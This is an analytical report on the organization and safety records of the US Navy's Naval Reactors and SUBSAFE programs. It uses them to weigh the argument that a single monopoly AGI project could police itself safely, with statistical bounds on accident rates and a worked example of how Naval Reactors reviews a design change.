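# Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the safety of a single AGI project

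## The two Navy programs and the question about AGI

Naval Reactors (NR), a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for every nuclear reactor that propels a Navy ship, from initial research to disposal. SUBSAFE, the Navy's Submarine Safety Program, is a separate set of rules and inspections that the Navy uses to certify that a submarine will keep water out and can recover from flooding. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, after the submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. NR reports no reactor accident in its history, and the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

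These records are relevant to the debate over whether a single project should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Some writers would prefer a single project, but one worry is that no rival or outside regulator could catch its mistakes. NR looks like a counterexample, since one organization has both built and policed a dangerous technology. How much we can conclude from this example depends on what the two Navy programs do, and they do rather different things.

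### Two hazards in one hull

A submarine's reactor supplies heat to a steam plant. According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), all US naval plants use a pressurized-water design with two closed loops of water. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and heat the water in the primary loop, where high pressure keeps it from boiling. Pumps drive this water through steam generators, where its heat crosses a watertight barrier into the secondary loop. The water there is at lower pressure, so it boils. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propeller and another to make electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. Nothing in the cycle needs air, so the main limit on how long the boat can stay submerged is its food supply.

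A submarine reactor's fuel can overheat or break and release radioactive material. Flooding is a separate hazard, and either can happen without the other. At depth, a failed pipe joint lets in seawater under great pressure, and the boat grows heavier. The crew has to stop the leak, drive the boat upward, or force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air before the boat sinks past the depth its hull can withstand.

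The two hazards are connected because a flooding submarine needs power to climb. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account of Thresher's loss, in which salt spray from a leak short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. Such a shutdown is not a reactor accident, so Thresher's loss does not count against NR's record. That record is therefore an incomplete measure of how safe nuclear submarines are.

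### How NR came to have one director

When the Navy became interested in reactors, a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), already had sole responsibility for developing atomic energy under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That same year, the Navy sent a small group to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to find out what a reactor could do for ships. The group's leading figure was Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer who had run the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships during the war.

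Rickover came back convinced that the Navy should begin with a submarine, but the AEC disagreed. According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, they disagreed about method as much as priority. The commission wanted its Argonne laboratory to study the options and give the Navy a concept, while Rickover thought the science was good enough and industrial engineers should do the remaining work. The commission gave way after Rickover drafted a letter for the head of the Bureau of Ships threatening to hire companies without it and, within 48 hours, got letters of support from the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Defense.

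On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a nuclear power branch inside the Bureau of Ships and put Rickover in charge of it. In February 1949, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, an account by an association of the office's alumni, he also became head of the AEC's Naval Reactors Branch. Yang explains that if the AEC refused something, Rickover could reply that the Navy considered it a priority, and if the Navy refused, he could invoke the AEC. The arrangement that admirers now cite as a model of safe organization therefore began as a way to get past refusals and was not designed for safety, though that does not make it a bad model.

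Unified control still left room for more than one reactor design, at least in the first decade. Westinghouse developed a pressurized-water reactor for Rickover, while General Electric developed one cooled by liquid sodium. Both went to sea, the first in USS Nautilus in 1955 and the second in USS Seawolf in 1957. Seawolf's steam generators leaked, and sodium reacts dangerously with water, so the Navy replaced the plant with a pressurized-water one in 1960. Every later class of US nuclear warship has used pressurized-water reactors.

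Rickover ran NR for more than 33 years, and much of his authority was personal. A submarine officer who had worked with him since the 1940s wrote the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a history that the Department of Energy commissioned. The officer calls Congress the real source of Rickover's power and says most of the Navy's leaders just waited for him to retire or die.

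He retired on January 31, 1982. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which turned the personal arrangement into an office. The order's stated purpose is to preserve the program's existing structure, policies and practices (Reagan Library, 1982). One director heads both the Navy's unit and the Department of Energy's, which the department inherited from the AEC in the 1970s. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless both departments' Secretaries agree to shorten or extend it. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, and may go directly to either Secretary.

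The order makes the director responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, training and final disposal, and also for prescribing and enforcing the standards for reactor safety. Civilian nuclear power divides these jobs between a company that runs the reactor and a separate government commission that licenses it.

In 1984 Congress passed a law that kept the order's provisions in effect. In 1999 another law set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within the Department of Energy and made NR's director a deputy administrator there. But the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* section gives the NNSA's head authority over all the agency's programs except the functions that the executive order assigns to NR. Under the current provision, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) section, which dates from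 December 18, 2025, the order stays in force until a law changes it, so a president cannot undo it with a new order.

In practice, four of the six past directors since Rickover served about eight years or more. Kinnaird McKee stayed for six, and John Richardson left after three to become Chief of Naval Operations. All six were four-star admirals. The current director still describes the job in the old way. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told a Senate subcommittee about NR's "cradle-to-grave responsibilities."

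In this report, a *single owner* is an organization of this kind, with authority over a technology and responsibility for it through its whole life. The owner need not do most of the work itself. Contractors operate NR's laboratories, private suppliers make the components, and two private shipyards build the ships. NR's headquarters is small, but it makes all the major technical decisions and stations its own people at the laboratories and yards to watch the work.

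### SUBSAFE divides what NR combines

Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the Navy organization that designs, buys and maintains ships, runs SUBSAFE. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a talk by a retired rear admiral, describes the program's deliberately narrow purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can control a flood and recover from it. SUBSAFE doesn't cover shipboard fires or electrical hazards, and NR is responsible for reactor safety. Years after his testimony, Sullivan told an audience of Navy engineers, "Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it" (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*).

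SUBSAFE also distributes power differently. In his 2003 testimony, Sullivan described three organizationally independent parts of NAVSEA headquarters. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and must comply with SUBSAFE's requirements. A safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including NAVSEA headquarters. Final decisions on technical requirements belong to the holders of *technical authority*, who set the requirements and grant or refuse exceptions to them. A program manager who is running late can ask for an exception but cannot approve one. NAVSEA gives technical authority by formal warrant to named experts, each within a defined field, and holds them accountable for their decisions.

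At NR the same person is responsible for both the work and its safety. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Admiral Frank Bowman, then NR's director, told a House committee in 2003 that he was both the program's director and its chief safety officer. Bowman presented this as a strength, saying that NR had so few layers of management that he heard of every safety issue as it happened. The committee was looking for models for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA had already treated the two Navy programs as separate subjects. According to NASA (2003), its team spent the second half of 2002 on SUBSAFE and only then turned to NR.

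The organization chart blurs this distinction a little. NR is formally part of NAVSEA, under the code 08, but its director bypasses NAVSEA and reports to the Chief of Naval Operations. NAVSEA is also reorganizing and, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, moving roughly 70% of its functions and workforce elsewhere in 2026. The Navy has not said publicly how this will affect NR.

### What the Navy example would have to prove

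A *monopoly AGI project* is a hypothetical public or private project, the only one developing AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines one version, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

The case for having only one project usually starts with racing, because developers with rivals have a reason to hurry. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organization Forethought, acknowledges that this pressure could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors at least a short monopoly, partly because a developer without close competitors would be able to pause for months at the most dangerous stage. Both pieces also discuss the risk that a single project would concentrate too much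 power.

Someone who favors consolidation could add the Navy programs to this case as proof that one owner can be safe. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* makes a related argument about the Navy's own use of AI, holding up NR as the kind of accountable organization that the Navy lacks for AI-enabled combat systems. But the article's praise is largely for how fast Rickover worked. He got nuclear power into a working submarine in under eight years. To argue from the Navy programs to a safe monopoly over AGI, an advocate has to establish three claims, each with its own evidence.

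One is that the programs were safe. Most of the familiar statements of this come from people with a stake in the programs. Williams (2026), who heads the NNSA, writes in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that American vessels have traveled more than 179 million miles under nuclear power without a reactor accident. This may well be true, but its value as evidence depends on what NR counts as an accident, who else has checked, and how many accidents one should have expected over the same period. Both programs' records are also narrow, since a submarine could burn or run aground without affecting either one.

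Another claim is that single ownership made the programs safe, but there are many other possible explanations. NR's reactors are small and stable, and the Department of Energy says they can handle sudden changes without immediate action by the operators. The crews train for a long time and live close to the reactor. Rickover himself may also have made a difference, as may his enemies. The foreword to Duncan's history suggests that any important failure would have given the Navy an excuse to remove him, so NR may have been careful partly because of hostile outsiders, whom a secure monopoly would not have. SUBSAFE splits authority among independent offices. If it did as well as NR, which concentrates authority in a director, then it isn't obvious that concentration made NR safe. Both programs do belong to the Navy, and the fairest test of single ownership would be to see how other single owners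 of similar machines have fared.

The last claim is that the same practices would work for AGI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe had made one of their "dumbest mistakes" by rejecting wholesale the safety practices of other engineering fields. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a February 2026 post written partly in reply, points out that engineers in those fields start from a written specification of what the system must do, whereas almost nobody working on AGI alignment thinks that writing one is the most important task. NR's headquarters writes specifications, but for a type of reactor that the Navy has operated since 1955. SUBSAFE can list the parts of a submarine that keep water out. It is much less clear what an equivalent list would contain for an AI system whose developers discover its abilities after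 training it.

This last claim can still be partly true even if the claim about ownership is false. Several competing AI companies could each adopt a rule that the manager responsible for the schedule may not waive a safety requirement, as long as each had independent experts with the power to refuse a waiver.

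## What the operating record shows

The case that the two programs were safe starts with numbers the Navy publishes about itself. A Department of Energy handbook reports that at the end of 2024 NR was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operated for one year). Its ships had traveled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. The previous edition (Department of Energy, 2021) gave 98 reactors, 7,100 reactor-years and 166 million miles. NR published no edition in the four years between, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's page *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025). The 97 reactors add about 97 reactor-years annually, so the total should now be near 7,800.

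Reactor-years are a more useful measure than miles, because sailing further doesn't make a ship's reactor more dangerous. How to interpret them depends on what NR would count as an accident.

### What NR means by a reactor accident

The handbook says that in all this time "there has never been a reactor accident," nor any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Williams writes that no American vessel has had a reactor accident, "nor any radioactive release, that has harmed human health or the environment." Because of the comma after "release," the condition about harm can apply to the accident too, so the claim would still be true if a reactor had been damaged without causing such harm. The comma is probably loose drafting, but neither sentence defines a reactor accident.

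The military's reporting codes come closer to a definition. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a private website's copy of these codes, describes one called "Faded Giant" for reactor and radiological events. It covers an uncontrolled chain reaction that damages the core, or a loss of coolant that releases a significant amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. It also covers smaller releases that could endanger someone, and events that senior officials would want to know about. The code uses the combined term "accidents/incidents" and doesn't distinguish between the two.

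NR seems to use "reactor accident" only for the most serious of these events. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, say that the radioactive material in the fuel could escape only if the fuel melted and the welded boundary around the reactor system broke. On this reading, a leak of cooling water from an intact reactor is not a reactor accident.

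USS Guardfish leaked primary coolant while submerged on April 21, 1973, according to Deseret News' *Did the Navy Hide a Big N Accident*. The crew surfaced, ventilated the boat, cleaned up the contamination and repaired the plant themselves. Five of them later went to a naval hospital for radiation monitoring. The deck log for that day records the submarine as under way "as before," and neither the log nor the ship's official history mentions the leak. William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies and Joshua Handler of Greenpeace made it public 16 years later. The Navy called the leak minor and said the reactor was undamaged, but could not explain the omissions. Arkin called it a major nuclear accident. The captain at the time considered it a minor mishap, though he added that "you can't take that lightly" when primary coolant leaks.

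On the facts reported, the Navy was entitled to leave Guardfish out of its count of reactor accidents, because nobody has produced evidence of core damage and a similar leak at a civilian power station would not count as a core-damage accident either. The missing log entry is more troubling, because it suggests that outsiders can't count the smaller events. The Los Angeles Times' *Sub Ships Out Amid Safety Allegations* reported that more than eight Guardfish sailors anonymously told a San Diego newspaper in 1991 that the boat was unsafe and its reactor leaked. The submarine sailed anyway, and the Navy retired it the following February.

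USS Houston is a milder case. In August 2008 the Navy disclosed that the submarine had been leaking tiny amounts of radioactivity in water for about two years, including during port visits in Japan. NR reports that since 1971 all its ships and facilities together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, including in foreign ports. Mueller and colleagues compare this to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. So the leak did no measurable harm, but it went unnoticed for about two years, and a count of accidents would not include that failure of detection.

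NR does nearly all the counting itself. Its staff write the annual reports on exposure and the environment, and its director approves them. A U.S. Navy instruction on nuclear weapon emergencies also gives the director's office a regulatory role in overseeing the response when a missile submarine's reactor is at risk. Because reactor designs and most operating records are classified or restricted, an outsider cannot make an independent count from the event reports, the formal accounts of departures from normal operation that go to NR headquarters.

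### Radiation exposure

NR publishes far more about radiation exposure, which happens every day. Exposure is measured in rem, a unit of dose that reflects the likely effect on the body. An average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives a total dose of 340 rem in 2025 for everyone monitored on ships, at bases and in shipyards. The average was 0.006 rem in the fleet and 0.009 rem in the shipyards, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) gives a total of 25.4 rem and an average of 0.005 rem for NR's laboratories and land-based reactors.

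Radiation exposures were higher in the program's earlier years. In 1966, personnel in the fleet and shipyards received a combined total of more than 22,000 rem, and 541 of them received more than 5 rem each. NR set a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, when federal rules still allowed more, and only one person exceeded it that year. The corresponding federal limit took full effect in 1994.

Some of the later improvement comes from a change in measurement. The fleet's total dose fell from 669 rem in 2008 to 213 rem in 2010, while ships were switching to new dosimeters, the badges that record a person's dose. The Navy subtracts natural background radiation from the new badges' readings. But by 2008 the combined total for fleet and shipyards had already fallen about 93% from its peak, so most of the decline is real.

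NR's count of errors is less useful because NR widened its definition of a "radiological incident" to include smaller and smaller mistakes as performance improved. This is a sensible way to keep people alert, but it means the number of incidents can't show a trend, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They instead use a steadier Department of Energy standard, which requires a formal accident investigation when an event exposes someone to 10 rem or more of external radiation. They report that no event in the program has ever reached that threshold, though one person in the 1960s received 9.7 rem within three months.

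The table of injury claims shows a risk of letting an organization report on its own safety, because NR decided which claims to include even though its radiation is alleged to have caused the injuries. The table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the program's history, 73 of them successful. Since 2023, however, NR has left out new claims that veterans file with the Department of Veterans Affairs, on the grounds that the department was granting them without scientific justification. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128. NR may well be right about the science, since 89% of the lifetime doses behind these claims were below 1 rem and the highest was 6. It also discloses the omission and the missing numbers in a footnote.

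Outsiders have checked parts of this record. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in 1983 and judged the chance of unreported accidents there "extremely small." In 1991 Congress's auditors finished a 14-month review of NR's Department of Energy sites and found that its laboratories measured and reported exposure accurately. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbors and, with state officials, checked the cleanup of radiological facilities at three shipyards that had stopped working on nuclear ships. Expeditions as late as 1998 to the wrecks of Thresher and of USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, found low levels of cobalt-60 from the coolant but no sign of fuel release.

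A large release would be hard to hide from this many people for seventy years, so I believe the claim that there has been no major release. These checks reveal much less about near misses inside a reactor compartment, and the two detailed reviews of radiation records are more than thirty years old.

### What zero accidents can prove

Assume that NR's count of zero is correct. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/T, which we can take as the highest rate that the record leaves plausible. For 7,600 reactor-years, that rate is one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years with 97 reactors.

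This is an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. The US civilian regulator uses one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from its operating record alone, NR would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. At its present size, that would take more than another two centuries. A single AGI project would find this much harder, because it would not have 97 similar machines to learn from. Ten years without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about 26% a year.

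NR's record can be compared with that of civilian power reactors, which have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. The chance that NR would have a clean record at the civilian accident rate depends on which civilian accidents one includes.

| Civilian accidents counted | Number | Expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one event | 3 | 1.1 | 32% |
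| The same accidents, counting all three melted reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1.9 | 15% |
| The three events plus four smaller fuel-melting accidents between 1966 and 1980 | 7 | 2.7 | 7% |

The first row is the fairest for major accidents because the formula assumes independent events, and one tsunami disabled all the Fukushima reactors. The last row, which adds Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, is arguably a better match for a claim as broad as "no reactor accident." Even so, the civilian total would have to reach eight before the probability of a clean naval record arising by chance fell below 5%.

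So an organization no safer than the world's civilian operators would have had a fair chance of matching NR's record by luck. The comparison is also rough. Naval reactors are much smaller than civilian ones and spend long periods at low power or shut down, which should make them safer. But they also pitch and roll in warships, change power quickly and are operated mostly by young sailors, which should add risk. We can't use these numbers to separate these effects from the quality of NR's management.

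### Submarine losses before and after SUBSAFE

SUBSAFE's record looks less strong when it is compared only with losses after World War II. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) says the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of World War I and 1963, and only one since, which SUBSAFE had not certified. *SUBSAFE*, a NASA presentation (Lloyd, 2006), lists all 16. Thirteen sank before the end of World War II and had little in common with a modern submarine. The other three were USS Cochino in 1949, USS Stickleback in 1958 or 1959 (the sources differ) and Thresher in 1963.

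The Navy lost three submarines from the end of the war through Thresher's sinking 17.6 years later, a rate of 0.17 a year. At that rate, it would have lost about 11 more between then and now. However, the rate is inflated because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to Thresher's sinking, so the "before" period was bound to end with a loss. Leaving out Thresher lowers the expected number to about 7.

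Rates based on two or three events are very uncertain, so a better test is how likely the timing of the losses would be if the yearly risk had never changed. In that case, the chance that all three postwar losses would fall in the first 17.6 of the 81 years since the war is about 1%. Without Thresher, the chance for the other two is about 5%. Either result suggests that something improved, though counting by years ignores changes in fleet size.

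The service dates in the Department of Energy handbook allow a count by submarine-years instead, at least for nuclear submarines. These had served about 76 submarine-years when Thresher sank, and they served roughly 5,500 more by the end of 2024. If certified boats account for 5,000 of these, the 95% upper bound on their loss rate is one per 1,700 submarine-years. At that rate, today's fleet of 69 would lose one every 24 years, which is close to the bound for reactor accidents.

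A bigger problem with the comparison is that most of the 16 losses were not the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) describes each one. Seven sank after collisions, including the former R-19, which was in British service when a Canadian warship rammed it by mistake. Another ran aground. Cochino sank after an electrical fire and battery explosions, and two boats disappeared for unknown reasons during wartime exercises. The other five flooded or failed on a dive without hitting anything: F-4 in 1915, S-5 in 1920, Squalus in 1939, O-9 in 1941 and Thresher.

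Stickleback was one of the seven collisions, so Thresher is the only postwar loss that clearly belongs to SUBSAFE's field. Excluding Thresher from the baseline, to avoid inflating the loss rate, leaves no relevant losses between 1945 and 1963. The expected number afterward is then also zero, so the clean record since 1963 is not statistical evidence that SUBSAFE works. A defender of SUBSAFE could reply that Thresher belonged to a new, deeper-diving class, so the older boats' luck was no guide to the danger ahead. That is a good argument, but it rests on engineering rather than on the count of losses.

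### Whether Scorpion belongs in the record

The one loss since 1963 is Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic on May 22, 1968 with 99 people aboard. Lloyd leaves it out of SUBSAFE's record on the grounds that the submarine was not certified and that SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss.

The second reason assumes more than is known about why the boat sank. NAVSEA says the cause is unknown. According to Cox, the court of inquiry could not reach a definite conclusion, although it listed a torpedo accident first among the possibilities. A later technical group that had photographs of the wreck couldn't determine the cause either. Certified pipes and valves might have made a difference if flooding came first, but probably not if a torpedo exploded.

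Scorpion's lack of certification is a good reason to exclude it when assessing whether certified submarines are safer, just as an untreated patient should not be counted against a drug. But any assessment of how well the Navy protected its crews after 1963 has to include Scorpion. Five years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine across the Atlantic. An organization's safety depends partly on how fast it applies a new safety rule and what it allows in the meantime.

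The Navy's usual comparison is also lopsided, because it counts losses from every cause before 1963 but only losses of certified boats afterward. Including Scorpion raises the chance of seeing such an uneven pattern of losses under a constant risk to about 3%, or 12% if Thresher is excluded. I still think submarines probably became safer, but these numbers alone give me only modest confidence.

### What the counts cannot show about causes

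Even if submarine losses did fall after 1963, the cause could be something other than the SUBSAFE certification system. Cox describes a top-to-bottom review of submarine design, construction, training and operation after the loss of Thresher, and only parts of it became SUBSAFE. Nuclear boats were also replacing diesel ones in the same years.

A count of zero losses also doesn't show how close the fleet has come to one. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor, injured 25 and wrecked the bow, but the boat still surfaced. Neither this collision nor an uneventful voyage adds to the count of lost submarines, but the collision is better evidence than many uneventful voyages that a damaged submarine can recover.

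NR has no earlier period to compare with, because one office has run the US Navy's reactors from the start. The exposure figures are the nearest thing to a test. The same office was in charge in 1966, when 541 people received more than 5 rem, and in 2025, when nobody received as much as 2 rem, so single ownership can't by itself explain the improvement. Mueller and colleagues credit specific practices, such as detailed planning, rehearsing jobs and enclosing radioactive work to contain contamination. An advocate of single ownership could answer that one office with full authority was able to impose the 5-rem limit and these practices everywhere at once, decades before the federal rule. Judging that answer requires looking at how NR makes and enforces its decisions.

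## How Naval Reactors makes technical decisions

The second volume of the *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange* (NASA, 2003), which compares NR with NASA's human spaceflight programs, is the best public description of how NR makes decisions. It explains NR's rules in detail, but it is weaker evidence of how well people follow them because of how NASA's team worked.

NASA's team attended five sessions with NR, totaling about 25 hours. Two were for introductions and planning, and one was a training seminar. The detailed discussions took about 12 hours over two days in June 2003, and NASA finished its report a month later. The head of NR's reactor safety section signed the description of NR to confirm its accuracy. His signature makes mistakes about the rules unlikely, but it also means NR approved the description. NASA lists no session at which its team watched NR settle a live dispute, and it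 gives no figures for how often NR's engineers dissent or how often the director sides with them.

The visitors also had a reason to look for strengths. NASA had lost Columbia that February, and the report, which calls NR "world-class," ends with a list of changes for NASA to consider.

### A small headquarters

In 2003 about 380 people worked at NR's headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Another 240 worked in field offices that oversee laboratories, shipyards and contractors. The two laboratories that design the reactors employed about 5,500 people. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy requested $2.39 billion for NR, only about 3% of it for program direction, which covers the department's share of NR's staff and oversight costs.

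Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, generally with no more than two technical levels below them. Some section heads are responsible for a kind of equipment, such as valves. Others are responsible for a complete system, such as the electrical plant, or a discipline, such as materials. Project officers look after the needs of particular ships. NR deliberately makes these responsibilities overlap, so a faulty valve concerns several section heads, each of whom can take the problem to the director. Every manager has technical training, including the one in charge of public communications. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, which makes it easier for an ensign who understands materials to contradict a captain who knows less about them.

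The heads of the field offices and laboratories also speak to the director privately at least every two weeks and send regular written reports. *Rickover's Lessons* (Yang) describes how Rickover started this practice by stationing technical experts at contractors' sites and having them report directly to him. If a manager withholds bad news, the director is therefore likely to hear it from someone else.

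NR depends on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which sell a large share of their output to the nuclear Navy. Its laboratory contracts cover costs plus a fee agreed in advance, with no bonuses, so the company running a laboratory earns nothing extra by finishing a design early or skipping a test. This is still the arrangement. ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026) describes the latest laboratory funding as "cost-plus-fixed-fee."

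The drawback is that a laboratory has little financial reason to economize, so NR has to control costs itself. Shipbuilding contracts still include bonuses for meeting cost and schedule targets, and component suppliers usually work for a fixed price, so they keep whatever they save. NR directs government inspectors who watch the suppliers' critical processes.

### One valve change from start to finish

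An invented example shows how NR's rules worked together in 2003. Suppose inspections of several submarines of the same class reveal unexpected wear in an isolation valve, which the crew can close to cut off part of the primary loop. An engineer at the Knolls laboratory in New York, which leads the design work for that class, wants to give the valve a harder sealing surface made of a cobalt alloy.

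The engineer first writes a recommendation. NR doesn't let the laboratories seek headquarters' agreement in advance, because it wants their own technical judgment rather than a guess at what headquarters would like to hear. Specialists at Knolls in every related field then review the recommendation. A chemist among them objects that cobalt particles will wear off the valve, pass through the core and become radioactive cobalt-60, which would increase the radiation dose to people who later work on the plant. The chemist prefers a cobalt-free alloy, but that alloy has a shorter test history.

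If the engineer still wants the cobalt alloy, the recommendation has to include the chemist's objection and explain why Knolls didn't accept it. An objection about reactor safety would also have to go to the laboratory's general manager. The engineer then sends the recommendation to headquarters, with a copy to the other laboratory.

At headquarters, the proposed change goes to an engineer in the valve section, at the lowest of NR's four levels of authority. This engineer asks other sections for comments, puts questions to Knolls, and consults more experienced colleagues. The engineer then decides whether to approve the change, approve it with comments, or reject it, and writes the official reply. NR expects the first version of that reply to be the engineer's best effort, not a rough draft for others to fix.

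Before the letter can go out, it needs concurrence, the written agreement of every affected specialist. The author lists who must concur and who only needs a copy. For this valve, the concurrence list might include materials, fluid systems, radiological controls, reactor safety and the project officer for the submarine class. It would be hard to leave out a difficult colleague, because anyone who receives a copy can ask to expand the list, and project officers have a particular duty to catch omissions.

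Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is acceptable in their own field and suitable overall. So a materials expert who likes the new alloy but doubts that the valve needs replacing can't just sign. If the new valve took longer to close, the change would also affect the crew. A section that includes fleet operators on shore duty would then have to concur, and NR might try the new procedure on a ship before issuing it generally.

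Meanwhile, a pink copy of the letter goes to the director. The custom dates from the days of carbon paper. Yang recounts that Rickover took the "pinks" home every night and read them, drafts included. When his managers protested that they couldn't keep track of everything their staff wrote, Rickover answered that they had to make sure he didn't know more about their shops than they did. A director who has doubts about a letter can put it on hold and bring in reviewers from other fields. The author, usually with the section head, must resolve those doubts before sending the letter.

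Suppose the radiological controls engineer shares the chemist's worry and refuses to concur. The two engineers try to settle it, and if they fail, their section heads try. If that fails too, the objector writes a dissent and the director hears both sides. The director can ask for more evaluation or decide. If the director chooses the cobalt-free alloy, the author has to either explain the change to everyone who had already agreed or recirculate the letter with a new pink copy. Even after Knolls receives the final letter, NR expects it to object if it thinks headquarters has made a technical mistake.

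Naval Reactors (NR) makes its technical decisions in writing. Nobody may authorize an action by email, and people who exchange official information by telephone have to document the call. Urgent equipment problems can go through a quicker process, but they still need a written record and all the necessary reviews. When there isn't time to settle a question fully, NR tends to choose the more cautious course and relax it later if further study allows.

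The paperwork remains useful long after the decision. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover said how valuable it was to be able to look up the reasons for an action years later. If the new valve failed after a decade, engineers could find out whether anyone had predicted the failure and why NR had gone ahead.

With this many signatures, each reviewer may rely on the others. Rickover argued in the same article that shared responsibility meant nobody was responsible. To address this, NR leaves responsibility for the change with the engineer who wrote the letter and that engineer's section head, however many others concur. NR also makes managers responsible for examining an issue critically even when nobody objects. Bowman, the director at the time, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important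 decision.

These rules make it hard for a known objection to disappear, but they help much less with dangers nobody has thought of. Without figures on dissent, it's impossible to know how often junior engineers actually challenge their seniors.

### Why the safety section has no veto

NR's reactor safety section reviews proposals on the same terms as the other sections. Its head manages no system or component, so he has no equipment budget to protect. The section calculates what would happen if a reactor produced too much power or lost cooling, and it follows safety problems at civilian plants. In the valve example, its engineers might ask whether the new sealing surface could keep the valve from closing during a leak. They can refuse to concur, but they can't block the change on their own. The director decides if nobody can settle the dispute lower down, as with any other technical dispute.

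NR wants the engineer who proposes a change to remain responsible for its safety, and its managers warn staff not to let outside review weaken that responsibility. NASA's team similarly found that each veto an organization gives an independent reviewer appears to reduce the project manager's authority, and with it the manager's accountability.

This is a reasonable argument, but it leaves serious safety disputes to a director who also has to deliver reactors that the Navy can use. According to NASA's report, NR protects reactor safety from budget and schedule pressure by managing its own projects. More accurately, that pressure falls on the director. By NR's account, its first prototype reactor had so many automatic safety interlocks that it kept shutting down, and Rickover had some of them disabled. He may well have been right, as the prototype went on to run successfully. Still, he didn't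 need a separate regulator's permission, which the operator of a civilian plant would need for a comparable change today.

NR does grant vetoes during reactor tests. Each new reactor has a Joint Test Group, with representatives from the shipyard, the crew, the lead laboratory and NR's field office. Its decisions must be unanimous, and any member can stop an operation that looks unsafe. It makes sense to give people more power to stop a test than to block a design change, because shutting down a reactor at the dockside usually makes it safer, while refusing to replace a worn valve may not.

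### Two laboratories and the limits of internal review

NR pays for two laboratories, Knolls and the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, which do no unrelated work. When NR wants a new reactor, it gives the functional requirements to both and chooses one to lead the design. The other leads on some components, contributes ideas on the rest, and reviews the detailed design. Headquarters doesn't normally recheck every calculation itself, but it can have one laboratory check the other's work thoroughly. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, Knolls leads the design for Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines, and Bettis leads for Ford-class aircraft carriers.

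A monopoly has few outside experts to consult, especially if it works in secret. NR keeps most of its technical requirements classified, so hardly anyone outside the program could check the valve calculations. The second laboratory gives NR reviewers who have the necessary knowledge and access but didn't produce the design. A monopoly AGI project would face the same shortage of informed outsiders and could pay a second team to check the first.

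However, the second team would not be fully independent. NASA's team devised a scale of reviewer independence, from 0 for people who report to the manager of the work to 5 for a separate organization with its own funding.

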